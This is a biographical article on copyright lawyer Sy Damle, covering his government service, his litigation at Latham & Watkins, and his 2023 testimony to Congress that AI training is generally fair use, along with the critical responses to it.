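# The career of Sy Damle, copyright lawyer for AI developers

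## From software developer to General Counsel of the Copyright Office, 1999 to 2018

Sarang "Sy" Damle is an American copyright lawyer. He was General Counsel of the US Copyright Office from July 2016 to May 2018 and is now a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins. His firm profile lists OpenAI as a client in all the copyright suits it faces over AI training, which involves copying large collections of text, images or music. It also lists Anthropic as a client in a suit by music publishers. Those suits depend largely on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a federal judge in Manhattan will soon consider fair use in the OpenAI litigation.

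### Copyright, fair use and statutory licences

Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a book, a song or a computer program, the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it, adapt it and perform it in public. It covers the author's expression but not facts or ideas, which anyone may use. Protection begins when the author writes the work down or records it. Registration with the Copyright Office is optional, although it brings advantages in a lawsuit.

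Fair use is the main general exception. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors, case by case:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, weighs towards fair use.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copying from a factual work is easier to defend than copying from a novel.
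3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

A statutory licence, also called a compulsory licence, lets someone use a work without the owner's permission but normally requires payment, whereas a user who wins on fair use needs no permission and pays nothing. *Meet the New Boss* (Castle, 2017) quotes a definition that an earlier General Counsel of the Copyright Office gave the Senate in 2004, in which the law obliges owners to license their works to certain kinds of user and the government fixes the price and terms. Congress created the first such licence for songs in 1909, partly in response to a Supreme Court ruling that piano rolls were not copies of the music they played. Its modern form is section 115 of the Copyright Act, which covers making and distributing recordings of a song. When the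 parties to a statutory licence cannot agree on a royalty, the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges in the Library of Congress, sets it.

The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, and Congress made it a separate department in 1897. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report* describes it as the principal adviser to Congress on copyright. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, issues the regulations. The General Counsel runs the agency's legal work, which includes drafting those regulations, helping with litigation and advising on what the statute means. The General Counsel may contribute much to a rule that only the Register and the Librarian of Congress sign, so it is hard to tell how much of the Office's output between 2016 and 2018 was Damle's own.

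### Software, law school and the Justice Department

Damle earned bachelor's degrees in systems science engineering and economics from the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He then worked as a software developer before studying law at the University of Virginia, where he graduated first in his class in 2005. He clerked for Judge Sandra Lynch of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office’s Deputy General Counsel Named Rising Star in Nation’s Capital* (2015), he credits Lynch with steering him towards a career in government.

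Damle handled appeals in the Justice Department's Civil Division from 2006 to 2013. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sarang (“Sy”) Damle Named General Counsel* (2016), he was lead counsel in more than 40 of them, mostly on intellectual property, administrative law and the separation of powers, and was also on loan to the White House for a time.

One of the appeals, *SoundExchange, Inc. v. Librarian of Congress* (D.C. Circuit, 2009), involved all three subjects. Damle argued for the government, defending a royalty rate that the Copyright Royalty Board had set for satellite radio. A recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Until 1995, the owner of the recording could not charge for broadcasts. Congress then created a right limited to digital transmissions, which satellite radio uses. The statute gave the Board four aims in setting rates: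 making creative works widely available, giving both sides a fair return, reflecting what each side contributed, and limiting disruption to the industry.

The Board started from comparable market deals, which gave it a range of 2.35% to 13% of a satellite company's gross revenue. The companies already paid the lower rate for compositions, and SoundExchange, which collects for recording owners, had proposed the higher one. The Board thought the evidence favoured the upper end. But the two satellite companies were not yet consistently profitable and had new satellites to pay for, and a jump to 13% would have hurt them badly. The Board settled on 6%, rising to 8% by 2012.

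SoundExchange argued that the Board had used the last two statutory aims as "trump cards" against a market price. It also argued that the Board had contradicted itself by relying on testimony about what share of total revenue the companies could bear, then applying the rate to less than total revenue. The government answered that substantial evidence supported the rate and that SoundExchange had shown no real inconsistency. The court agreed with the government. It reasoned that the Board had never found that 13% best served the first two aims, and that the statute did not require a market rate in any case. It also noted that the experts, including SoundExchange's own, had left out various kinds of revenue too.

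The government conceded a smaller point, that the Board had made a legal error by including the fee for "ephemeral copies" in the main rate. Satellite companies store these copies on a computer in order to broadcast recordings, and the law requires a separate fee for them. The Register of Copyrights had already called the Board's approach a legal error because the two fees go to different groups of people. SoundExchange wanted the court to assign 8.8% of the total royalty to the copies, and Sirius XM wanted zero. The court found too little evidence for any figure and sent the question back to the Board.

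As a Justice Department lawyer, Damle's job was to defend the agency's decision, which set a lower price than the owners wanted, so the case is not evidence of his own view of copyright.

The case is also known for a short concurrence by Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court. The Constitution requires the President to nominate "principal officers" and the Senate to confirm them. The Librarian alone appointed the royalty judges and could remove them only for cause, and nobody above them seemed able to reverse their rates. Kavanaugh cited government counsel's agreement at oral argument that neither the Librarian nor the Register could change a rate. Damle argued for the government that day, so he presumably made the concession. No party had raised the constitutional question in time, and the court did not decide it. In 2012, in another case, the court held the arrangement unconstitutional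 and fixed the defect by letting the Librarian remove the judges at will.

Damle also worked on the government's brief in another royalty appeal in 2009, over webcasting rates, which the D.C. Circuit lists his colleague Mark Freeman as arguing. His Federalist Society biography adds Supreme Court briefs in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, on how much detail a complaint must contain, and in a dispute over whether remote digital video recorders infringe copyright. The society, a legal organisation at whose events he has spoken, notes that speakers usually supply these biographies themselves.

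He left the Justice Department in 2013 and spent eight months as senior counsel at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that regulates consumer lending.

### Four years at the Copyright Office

Damle joined the Copyright Office in 2014 as Special Advisor to its General Counsel, Jacqueline Charlesworth. He became Deputy General Counsel on 12 January 2015, still reporting to Charlesworth (U.S. Copyright Office, 2015), and succeeded her as General Counsel and Associate Register of Copyrights on 31 July 2016. Maria Pallante, the Register who had promoted him both times, left that autumn, and he served the rest of his term under an acting Register, Karyn Temple Claggett. His deputy, Regan Smith, took over on 27 May 2018 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Regan A. Smith Named General Counsel*, 2018), and Damle went to Latham.

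Official documents connect him by name to a handful of projects, two of them from his time as deputy. In September 2015 the Office described him as a principal drafter and supervisor of its sixth "triennial rulemaking". The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, and every three years the Office works out which users should have an exemption. As a former programmer, he was an obvious choice for this work, since the requests tend to concern software and devices. Pallante had also praised his command of technology when nominating him for a legal newspaper's list of rising lawyers.

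The Office also credited him with helping to lead *Copyright and the Music Marketplace*, its February 2015 study of music licensing. His share is hard to measure, because the notice of his promotion a year later lists the same study among Charlesworth's achievements. Among other things, the study recorded a widespread complaint that the section 115 licence was unfair to songwriters. *Music Modernization Act* (2018), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill of that name, cites the study as having identified problems that needed action from Congress.

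As General Counsel, Damle is listed as the first contact on rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of regulations. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Technical Amendments* (2017) corrected cross-references and removed expired provisions. The Office's *Fees for Electronic Recordation and Notices of Intention* (2017) made a more substantive change. Parties to a bulk sale or license of copyrights can record the document with the Office, where staff were typing lists of hundreds or thousands of titles into the catalogue by hand. The rule cut the fee for most filers who sent the list as a spreadsheet. Under it, 51 to 500 additional titles cost $225 with a spreadsheet, compared with $35 for every ten titles without one. The Acting Register signed the rule and the Librarian approved it. The contact line shows that Damle's department handled the matter, but not who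 devised the scheme.

His Federalist Society biography claims much more, including that he led the Office's first comprehensive revision of its regulations in decades, concluded over 20 rulemakings, and played a central role in every significant copyright case to reach the Supreme Court in those years. It also says that he wrote binding opinions on novel legal questions for the Copyright Royalty Board, whose rates he had once defended in court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *NewsNet Archive* lists rules from the end of 2017 on recording documents, secure tests, and the reports that cable and satellite companies file. Those headlines don't name any officials, so they support the general picture of a busy agency better than the figure of over 20 rulemakings.

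### The "address unknown" notices

The main criticism of Damle's years in government comes from songwriters' advocates and concerns the section 115 licence. A company that wants to use a song under that licence must send the song's owner a "notice of intention". If the Copyright Office's public records do not identify the owner and give an address, the company may file the notice with the Office instead. Under another clause of the statute, as it then stood, an owner earned no royalties until those records identified them, and could not recover for earlier uses. Together, these clauses, which Congress wrote long before streaming existed, let a streaming service hold a valid licence for a song and owe nothing until the records identified the owner.

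For years few companies used this route. The Trichordist's *Hey Alexa, Where's My Money?* (2017), a post on a blog that campaigns for musicians, reported a total of 4,800 notices between 2010 and 2015. On 13 April 2016, the Office announced that it would accept these notices electronically in bulk. Castle, a music lawyer in Texas who became the practice's most persistent critic, cites a count by the tracking company Rightscorp of more than 25 million notices by mid-January 2017. Amazon had filed about 19.4 million of them, Google 4.6 million and Pandora 1.2 million. Several services could file on the same song, so there were fewer songs than notices.

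The Office began planning for electronic filing well before Damle arrived. In a May 2012 proposal, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Electronic filing in the Copyright Office of Notices of Intention* (2012), the Office said it already accepted paper notices listing many songs with no known owner. In the final rule that November, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Electronic Filing in the Copyright Office of Notices of Intention* (2012), it cited a "growing need" for electronic filing because companies were using so many works whose owners they could not effectively notify. Only two commenters responded, both in favour. One, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, asked for a publicly searchable database of notices, which the Office promised in a later upgrade. The Office also said that it would not check notices for errors or legal sufficiency, and that any dispute belonged in court.

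The U.S. Copyright Office's announcement, *Section 115 NOIs May Now Be Filed With Office In Bulk* (2016), gave greater efficiency and lower costs for licensees as the reasons for the change. Under the Office's *Requirements and Instructions for Electronically Submitting a Section 115 Notice of Intention*, a company filled in a spreadsheet and paid $75 plus $10 for each additional hundred titles. A notice covering 10,000 songs therefore cost $1,075, compared with $20,075 at the paper rate the Office quoted in 2017.

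The services had a practical case for this. Music Reports, which handled licensing for them, said that no workable process had existed for the hundreds of thousands of recordings that reach digital services each month. One of its executives told *Billboard* that many of the new songs came from independent writers who did not understand music publishing, and that ownership data for their work often did not exist.

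Castle replies that the filers often knew who the owners were, or could easily have found out. Google had bought a company with a large database of song ownership, and it was already paying many songwriters through YouTube. Music Reports sold a database that it said covered virtually all commercially significant music. But the statute mentioned only the Office's records, not what a company knew from other sources. Those records were also incomplete. Registrations from before 1978 were on paper cards, so a search of the online catalogue would miss them, and Castle found the Beach Boys' "Surfer Girl" in one of Google's filings. New songs could be missing too, because the Office took six to ten months to process an electronic registration, and a song may earn the most in those months.

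Some filings look like plain mistakes. Google filed a notice for Sting's "Fragile" under the title "Fragile (Live)", apparently taken from the recording, and a search for that title would not find the registered song. Hypebot's *Could It Be Time For Inspector General To Review Copyright Office’s Administration* used the same song to argue for an official investigation. Castle also argued that companies had to send regular statements of account even when they owed nothing, that none had done so to his knowledge, and that owners could therefore terminate the licences. That argument is separate from whether the Office should have accepted the notices, and it depends on a reading of the statute that favours songwriters.

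The Copyright Office could hardly have refused the notices altogether, because the statute provided that filing with the Office "shall be sufficient" when its records named no owner. But the Office did control the form of the notices, the fee and the amount of checking, and on each of these it chose what was easiest for large filers. Critics have good grounds to object to those choices, which left songwriters to download compressed spreadsheets and search them for their own titles.

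They have much weaker evidence for attributing the decision to Damle. The Trichordist's *Sy Damle Strikes Again*, a repost from the blog MusicTechPolicy, invites readers to guess which Copyright Office lawyer was "principally involved" in letting the companies file about 100 million notices, and hints that it was the one who soon left for private practice. The post provides no document to support this. It refers to the 2017 article as its author's own work, so Castle evidently wrote both. The 2017 article never mentions Damle.

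Official records do not show what part Damle played. Pallante and the then Librarian, James Billington, signed the 2012 rule two years before Damle joined, and the contact on it was a different lawyer. The April 2016 announcement names nobody; Damle was then the deputy, with both Charlesworth and Pallante above him. He became General Counsel that July, and most of the notices arrived while he held that post. Judging only from his job, his department very probably gave advice on them, and he may well have had the standing to press for tighter rules.

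Damle's name appears on only one rule about notices of intention, the fee rule of November 2017, which made filing more expensive. It ended free filing for notices that a company had mailed to an owner's last known address and that were returned undelivered. The Office had received just over 800 of these in 2016 and more than 2,000 by the autumn of 2017, and staff had to process each one by hand. The rule did not affect the millions of bulk notices, for which companies already paid, so it is little evidence of what Damle thought of them.

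Congress closed this route with the Music Modernization Act, which became law on 11 October 2018, some four months after Damle left. The Office then stopped taking the notices for digital uses. Under the system described in the House committee's report of April 2018, a digital service that could not find a song's owner would no longer file with the Office. Instead, it would have to keep looking and eventually hand over the accrued royalties to a new collective that would license songs to all digital services. While the bill was pending, Hypebot's *Music Modernization Act Ignores 60M Copyright NOIs* complained that the bill did nothing to make the services pay for songs covered by the roughly 60 million notices already on file.

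## Copyright practice at Latham outside AI, from 2018

On 29 May 2018, two days after Damle's successor took over at the Copyright Office, Latham announced that he would join the firm in September. According to Latham & Watkins' *Former General Counsel of the United States Copyright Office to Join Latham* (2018), he would be a partner in the Intellectual Property Litigation Practice in Washington and work on copyright lawsuits, rate-setting and regulation, including disputes over music, software and the internet.

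Damle is now Global Chair of Latham's Copyright, Privacy & Communications Practice and Global Vice Chair of its Artificial Intelligence Practice. The firm's profile gives no date for either appointment, but the legal directory Chambers lists both titles in *Sy Damle* (2026).

Latham & Watkins lists Damle's cases for both copyright owners and users of copyrighted work. The owners are all companies, most of them protecting software, and none is a writer, musician or publisher. The users include streaming services, radio broadcasters, and a maker of networking equipment accused of copying code that implements a networking standard. The list gives clients and results but rarely Damle's own role, which court filings and press reports show better.

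### Oracle and Johnson & Johnson

The largest jury award on the list went to Oracle, which owns Solaris, an operating system for large servers. Oracle required customers to buy a support contract for each server that received its software updates. A smaller company, Terix, copied the updates for its own support customers. Oracle recovered more than $50 million from Terix, and four former Terix executives later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal Oracle's intellectual property.

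In 2016 Oracle sued Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had used Terix to support some of its own customers. Oracle claimed that HPE had itself installed patches unlawfully and was liable for Terix's copying. The second claim was for vicarious infringement, which requires that a company had the power to stop someone else's copying and profited from it. According to Courthouse News Service, HPE replied that Oracle had not shown that HPE could control Terix or knew of any infringement. HPE also blamed Oracle for confusing customers about their rights after Oracle bought Sun, the previous owner of Solaris.

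HPE won on summary judgment in 2019, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, reversed that ruling in 2020. After a trial of nearly four weeks, a jury in Oakland found for Oracle on 14 June 2022. It set damages at $30 million for copyright infringement and $24 million for interfering with Oracle's customer contracts. Oracle had sought about $128 million. It could collect only the larger sum, according to CRN's *HPE Must Pay Oracle $30M In Long-Running Legal Dispute, Jury Rules*. The companies then settled confidentially, so the amount HPE paid is not public.

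Todd (2022), in *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout Outs*, names Damle as one of three partners on an eleven-lawyer team in Oracle America's case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). A Daily Journal profile of the case, *Oracle America Inc. v. Hewlett Packard Enterprise Inc* (2023), identifies another partner, Christopher Yates, as a lead trial lawyer. Yates credited the third, Sarah Ray, with a pivotal cross-examination about HPE's control over Terix. Damle was evidently a senior member of the team, but neither account describes his part in the trial.

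Latham also credits him with work for Johnson & Johnson in a dispute with Alcon, a rival maker of eye-care products, over software for laser eye surgery. The dispute ended in a settlement of nearly $200 million. Johnson & Johnson sued in 2020 over 12 patents and later added copyright claims, alleging that Alcon had put at least 26,000 lines of Johnson & Johnson's code into a competing laser system, including typos and dates from before Alcon's product existed. MedTech Dive reported that Johnson & Johnson's damages expert put the possible award at $3.1 billion, based on Alcon's sales of lenses to doctors who had the laser.

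The two sides settled in February 2023, the month the trial was due to start, so no jury ruled on the alleged copying. Alcon (2023) announced that it would pay $199 million, that each company would license certain intellectual property to the other, and that the deal covered their related disputes worldwide. The payment also settled patent claims, although Latham calls this a software copyright case, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the money was for the code. Latham's profile does not include a description of Damle's role in the case.

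### Apple v. Corellium

Damle also represented Apple against Corellium, which Latham does not name but describes as a seller of virtual, web-based versions of Apple's mobile operating system. PacerMonitor, a website that republishes court dockets, lists Damle among Apple's twelve lawyers in the appeal.

Corellium sells software that runs a virtual iPhone on hardware Apple did not make. Its main customers are security researchers looking for flaws in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. They can pause the system's processes, alter its core, and clone the virtual phone to run many tests from the same starting point. An ordinary iPhone does not allow this. The software creates the virtual phone by modifying a copy of iOS, which anyone can download free from Apple's servers. Apple offered about $23 million for Corellium in 2018, but the two companies could not agree on a price, and Apple sued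 in August 2019.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted Corellium's main defence, fair use, and ruled for the company on copyright in its *Order on the Parties' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2020). The court left open Apple's separate claim that Corellium had broken Apple's digital locks. Apple brought that claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose exemptions Damle had worked on at the Copyright Office. By the time Apple appealed, only the copyright claims remained.

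On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit agreed in *Apple Inc. v. Corellium, Inc.* (8 May 2023) that copying iOS was fair use, and found that all four factors favoured Corellium.

On the first factor, the purpose of the use, Apple argued that Corellium had merely moved iOS to a different medium, and that the purpose was not new because researchers already used Apple's own versions of iOS to look for flaws. The judges replied that Corellium had added tools that made deeper research possible. They compared the case to Google Books, in which another appeals court had let Google copy millions of books to build a search engine. That search engine was transformative even though scholars could already look for a word by hand in a library. The judges called Corellium's product "moderately transformative" and gave little weight to its high price, since many fair uses are commercial.

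On the second factor, the nature of the work, Apple called iOS highly creative. The judges accepted that it contained a great deal of creativity, but held that an operating system is mainly functional and so receives less protection than a novel or a painting.

On the third factor, the amount taken, Apple complained that Corellium had copied all of iOS. But Apple had weakened this argument by admitting that a virtual phone could not realistically work without the entire system. The judges added that a flaw could be anywhere in the code, so researchers needed access to all of it.

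The fourth factor, harm to the market, was a closer question. The virtual phone was a poor substitute for an iPhone. It could not make calls, take photographs or download apps from Apple's store, and Corellium had sold about forty units, compared with more than two billion Apple devices. But Apple argued that Corellium competed with Apple's own tools for developers and researchers, including a program that would supply custom iPhones to approved security researchers. The judges answered that a copyright owner cannot claim a market for transformative uses simply by entering it first.

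The appeals court sent two questions back to the trial judge, who had not separately considered whether Corellium infringed the copyright in Apple's icons and wallpapers or whether it was liable for infringement by its customers.

Ten days after the decision, the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of Prince based on a photograph. It held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph. Apple asked for a rehearing based on that ruling. The Eleventh Circuit (2023) refused in August, noting that Apple's counsel had said at oral argument that the Warhol case had little bearing on this one.

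The docket does not show who argued for Apple, and it is unclear whether Damle worked on the case before the appeal. He is not among the four Latham lawyers on the cover of Apple's *Reply in Support of Rehearing En Banc* (2023). The appeals court's opinion was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. Even so, its reasoning helps defendants who copy whole works for a new purpose, as AI developers say they do. Damle's AI clients need a broad reading of fair use, the opposite of what Apple needed in this case.

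### Apple's emoji

Cub Club sued Apple when Apple offered its own set of emoji with different skin tones. Katrina Parrott had founded the company to sell such emoji after her daughter remarked in 2013 that it would be nice to have emoji that looked like the sender. Cub Club had registered copyrights in images of hands and other body parts, each in five shades. In its motion to dismiss, Apple (2021) argued that Cub Club was claiming the idea of varying an emoji's skin tone, which copyright does not protect.

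A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in February 2022. The judge held that Cub Club could stop only "virtually identical" copies, because there are only so many ways to draw a thumbs up and so many realistic skin colours. Apple's emoji differed in shape, shading and exact colour. The judge allowed Cub Club to amend its complaint but doubted that it could succeed. Goldman, in *Apple Defeats Copyright Lawsuit Over Emoji Depictions*, thought the ruling plainly right. He also noted that Apple had pressed the Copyright Office for broader protection of individual emoji, a position that encourages suits like this one.

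Latham lists the case among Damle's matters, but he is neither among the firm's four lawyers on Apple's motion nor on the list of Apple's counsel that The Texas Lawbook printed while the suit was still in Texas. He may have advised without appearing in court.

### Royalties for streaming and radio

His music work brought him back to the Copyright Royalty Board, where, according to Latham, he has represented the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the trade group for American radio and television stations, in successive proceedings.

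One of these set royalties for 2021 to 2025. A radio station needs a licence for recordings only when it streams its programme online. Two statutory licences cover this, one for the stream and one for the ephemeral copies. Both apply only to services that do not let listeners play songs on demand. The Board sets the rates and terms every five years. NAB's *The Copyright Royalty Board Receives Extension to Render its Decision* describes a "trial-like" process, held remotely because of the pandemic, in which music services and radio stations faced record labels and SoundExchange.

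The Board sets royalties per performance, meaning one song streamed to one listener. According to SoundExchange's *2021 CRB Webcasting Ruling Update*, the Board set the rate at $0.0026 for paid services and $0.0021 for those that rely on advertising. SoundExchange had asked for $0.0031 and $0.0024, and the broadcasters had wanted rates reduced. At the advertising rate, a station that plays 15 songs in an hour to 1,000 online listeners owes $31.50 for 15,000 performances, compared with $36 under SoundExchange's proposal.

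The broadcasters mainly argued that a station streaming its ordinary programme should pay less than a "custom radio" service such as Pandora, which adapts the music to each listener. The Board rejected this and set one rate for all commercial services, as Nevada Broadcasters Association's *Court Rejects Appeals of Copyright Royalty Board Decision on 2021-2025 Webcasting Royalties* explains. NAB appealed, and so did SoundExchange, which wanted higher rates.

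Damle's name is on NAB's briefs in that appeal, although his colleague Samir Deger-Sen argued it. Damle, who as a government lawyer in 2009 had defended a Board rate that SoundExchange thought too low, was now challenging one that the broadcasters thought too high. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Board on every point in *National Religious Broadcasters Noncommercial Music License Committee v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2023). NAB and SoundExchange reached a settlement for the next period, 2026 to 2030, according to a Copyright Royalty Board notice (2026).

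Latham's profile lists three more music clients, with little detail. Damle represented Spotify in litigation over what it pays to license compositions, and the Digital Media Association, a trade group for streaming companies, in regulatory proceedings on copyright. He also represented commercial radio stations against Broadcast Music Inc., which licenses public performances of songs on behalf of songwriters and publishers. In all three he represented the side that pays for music, as he did for NAB.

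### Teaching, the Restatement and rankings

Damle has taught copyright law at George Washington University. GW Law's *Sy Damle* gives his title as Professorial Lecturer in Law. He has also been an adviser to the Restatement of Copyright Law, a project of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its restatements summarise areas of law for courts to consult. Advisers comment on drafts that others write, so the role does not by itself show that he shaped any passage. Latham's current profile puts both roles in the past, while the university's page and the firm's text in Chambers use the present tense.

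Chambers ranks him in four categories in its 2026 American guide. He is in Band 1, the top tier, for intellectual property work on AI nationwide and for trademark, copyright and trade secrets in Washington. He is in Band 3 for media and entertainment in Washington and for trademark and copyright nationwide. Chambers prints its own short assessments and anonymous comments alongside a biography that Latham supplied. One comment praises his "behind the scenes insight", which is consistent with his frequent work on teams where another lawyer argued the case.

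Other directories add little independent evidence. The Legal 500's *Sy Damle* reproduces much the same biography, labelled as the firm's content, and shows no ranking. BTI Consulting's *Sy Damle* also repeats the firm's text, but names him an "All-Star" and includes two admiring comments from unnamed clients.

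## The case he made to Congress in 2023, and the replies

In 2023 Congress began to consider whether AI developers should need permission to train their models on copyrighted work. Damle argued that it should leave the law as it was. What the public knew about his clients changed between April and October:

| Date | Event | Client named at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Copyright Office listening session | Andreessen Horowitz |
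| 17 May | Testimony to a House subcommittee | None; he spoke for himself |
| August | Court filing in a lawsuit against OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Open letter to Congress | None; his name was not on it |
| 23 October | Politico's report on who wrote the letter | OpenAI |

The U.S. Copyright Office held four online sessions on generative AI that spring, listed by subject in its *Spring 2023 AI Listening Sessions* (2023). Damle took part in the one on books, journalism and software. The office's transcript, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Literary Works, Including Software, Listening Session* (2023), lists him under Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

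Four weeks later he told the House subcommittee on intellectual property, under oath, that he was testifying "solely in my personal capacity" and not for his firm or its clients. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, introduced him as a former software engineer and former General Counsel of the Copyright Office. Neither man mentioned in his opening remarks that Damle had appeared for an AI investor the month before.

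His work for OpenAI was public by September. The August filing named him among the company's lawyers, and Law360's *The Latham Atty Reportedly Behind AI Letter To Congress* places him on the team defending it against the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors.

### The testimony of 17 May

Damle began his testimony with the benefits he expected from AI in science, medicine, defence and business, according to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023). He warned that another country could take the lead if Congress restricted AI development in the United States.

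He called artists' fear of being replaced genuine, but said that people had feared earlier technologies in the same way and had been wrong. His example was photography, which one nineteenth-century critic expected to "corrupt art altogether". Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer who testified after him, said that photographers were used to new technology and expected it to make good pictures easier to create. They objected to developers using their photographs without permission or payment. The comparison with photography doesn't answer that objection, because building a camera didn't require copying millions of paintings.

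Damle then made his main argument, that training would "generally" be fair use. Some models might well go too far, he said, but the courts could deal with those. He said he understood why artists disliked models that could imitate their style, but that copyright had never given anyone a monopoly over a style.

Damle explained his reasoning most fully to Kevin Kiley, a California Republican. Kiley asked about someone who borrows every library book on Abraham Lincoln, learns from them and writes an essay. Damle changed the example so that the reader photocopied the books. He said this would be infringement without a fair use defence, but that copying the books only to learn facts, and then writing something that did not infringe them, was "quintessential fair use". He saw training the same way. A developer copies the works, the model derives statistical facts from them, and the output draws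 on those facts.

Damle told members that his written testimony set out "a long line of cases". In his oral testimony, he cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that home recording on a VCR could be fair use, its more recent ruling on the reuse of software interfaces, and the Google Books case. He also mentioned Napster, the music-sharing service that lost its case, to show that fair use did not excuse every new technology. The Google Books case is the closest to AI training because Google copied whole books. But its search engine showed only short extracts, whereas a generative model can produce new books and songs that compete with existing ones. Damle noted that the court had also examined how Google got its copies, an issue that became important in later lawsuits against AI developers.

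He was less careful about style. He named the cases over Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven" and Robin Thicke's "Blurred Lines" as examples of courts treating a borrowed style as infringement. Thicke did lose, but Led Zeppelin won, as the congressman who raised that case had just said.

Members also asked whether anyone could own what a model produces. Damle agreed with the Copyright Office that a picture made from a simple prompt has no human author and so no copyright. He thought most real cases would involve much more human work, such as editing an image or going back and forth with the model, and that courts would have to decide them one at a time.

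### Downloading Taylor Swift

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, tested the argument with an example. He asked whether he would owe Taylor Swift anything if he built a commercial music generator and trained it on every song on the internet, including all of hers, without her permission.

Damle first said that the answer depended on how Lieu trained the model and would take a "case-by-case determination". Lieu told him to assume ChatGPT's model. Damle replied that extracting unprotectable facts from songs and using them to generate a new work was not infringement. Lieu said he was asking only about training. Damle answered that it was fair use "just on the training side, if that's all that happens". Lieu asked whether training meant downloading the songs. Damle said that it did, and that this "would be fair use". He had started to explain the premise of any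 fair use case when Lieu interrupted with another question.

Lieu asked why, in that case, YouTube pays Swift. Damle said that YouTube streams her songs to listeners, which is a public performance. He said that ChatGPT might exceed fair use if it simply printed her lyrics, but that a new song like one of hers would not infringe copyright. Nor, he said, would an imitation of her voice, although other laws might forbid it. He doubted that Lieu could copyright the new song.

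Damle answered the question about the new song too hastily, treating it as a question about style when Lieu had described a song similar to one of Swift's "in terms of lyrics". Lyrics are protected expression, and a song that copied enough of them would infringe, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The three creators on the panel wanted a different rule. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, asked for "consent, credit, and compensation" and warned that AI-generated music would dilute the market for human work. Dan Navarro, a songwriter and singer, told the subcommittee, "My music isn't data." Sedlik said that stock photo agencies already sold licences for AI training, so developers who copied pictures without paying were damaging an existing market. All three said they would license their work if they could agree on terms.

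Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been talking to members of Congress that week. Altman had spoken of new models under which people would be paid if an AI system used their content or style. Damle held that the law did not require payment for either use.

Issa pressed him on this at the end. Damle had compared training to human learning and said that machines needed billions of works because they learned inefficiently. Issa replied that being "a bad student" didn't excuse anyone from paying for the textbooks. Damle said that whether developers should pay was "a different question". That is a fair distinction, because a use can be lawful and still seem unjust to the people whose work it depends on. But Congress writes the law, so Issa's question was appropriate for the hearing.

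### Baumgarten's letter

Jon Baumgarten, another former General Counsel of the Copyright Office, gave the sharpest reply. He held the post from 1976 to 1979 and worked on the Copyright Act of 1976. In a letter to the subcommittee on 22 May, Baumgarten (2023) called Damle's claim "over-generalized, oversimplified and unduly conclusory" and said that it might be "simply wrong". He wrote that fair use requires a detailed look at several factors in each case. He pointed to the Supreme Court's ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which came out the day after the hearing. According to Law360, Damle had been on the foundation's legal team.

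Baumgarten took Damle to be saying that training was "almost categorically privileged", apart from a few cases of memorisation. The phrase is Baumgarten's, but IPWatchdog's *Former Copyright Office GC Tells House IP Subcommittee His Counterpart Got It* quoted it as Damle's own contention. A footnote to the letter quotes Damle accurately, including the words "generally" and "if that's all that happens", but leaves out his first answer to Lieu, that each model would need its own analysis.

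Damle was therefore less categorical than Baumgarten suggested, but his qualifications conceded little. He was sure of the result if a model took only facts from the works, but whether models do so is one of the two sides' main disputes. He also said little about the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market, which was the creators' chief worry. A member of Congress could easily have left the hearing thinking that the law on training was more settled than it was.

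Jacqueline Charlesworth, Damle's predecessor as General Counsel, later challenged the same argument in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (Charlesworth, 2025). She disputes that Google Books and similar precedents cover generative AI, and that a model learns only information that copyright does not protect. The Copyright Office took a position between the two sides. Its report on training, which ML Strategies quotes, accepts that some training is fair use. But it says that using "vast troves of copyrighted works" commercially to make competing content goes beyond established limits, especially if the developer got the works illegally.

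Baumgarten's main evidence was the history of photocopying. From the 1960s, he recalled, many people were certain that photocopying was fair use. They argued that everyone did it, that schools and laboratories depended on it, that nobody could ask thousands of authors for permission, and that restrictions would put the country behind its competitors. Damle and other witnesses had made similar arguments about AI. Publishers went on to win two important photocopying cases, against the oil company Texaco in 1994 and against a Michigan copy shop in 1996. Baumgarten disclosed that he had represented the publishers in both.

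The Texaco case counts against Damle's Lincoln example because it shows that copying something to learn from it is not always fair use. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles to keep for their research, and the court ruled against the company. The copy shop is a weaker comparison because it sold students the same pages that the publishers sold, whereas a language model normally produces new text. Baumgarten left out a 1973 case in which a federal court held that government medical libraries could photocopy journal articles for researchers. The Supreme Court, evenly divided, let that decision stand. The history of photocopying is good evidence that confident predictions about fair use can fail, but it doesn't show how courts should decide the AI cases.

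### Could a collective licence work?

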